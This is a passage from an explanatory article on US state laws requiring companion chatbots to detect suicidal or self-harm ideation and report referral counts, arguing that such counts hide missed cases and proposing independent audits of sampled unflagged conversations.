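| Oregon, from January 2027 | Use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Its protocol and a yearly public count of referrals |
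| Washington, from January 2027 | Use "reasonable methods" to identify suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Its protocol and the number of referrals in the previous year |

Oregon's law goes furthest on what a chatbot must do after a referral. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must provide additional intervention based on clinical best practice, which the law does not define. Gluck also notes that the broader definitions in California and Washington may cover some general-purpose chatbots.

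More recent laws focus on children. California enacted several in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A New York law signed in October requires companies to block "harmful features", such as a chatbot pretending to be a friend, for users under 18 (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

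The duties that Gluck describes include no minimum sensitivity and no estimate of missed cases. The yearly count of referrals doesn't show how many cases a company missed. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts during the year, and each reports 10,000 referrals. One may have referred exactly those users, while the other referred 2,000 of them and 8,000 novelists, students and people who were joking. A company that improved its detection might also report more referrals and look as if its chatbot had become more dangerous.

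States could make the reports far more informative by requiring companies to have independent readers check a random sample of unflagged conversations. Each company would publish the sample size, the number of suicidal users the readers found in it, and the share of the company's referrals that were correct.
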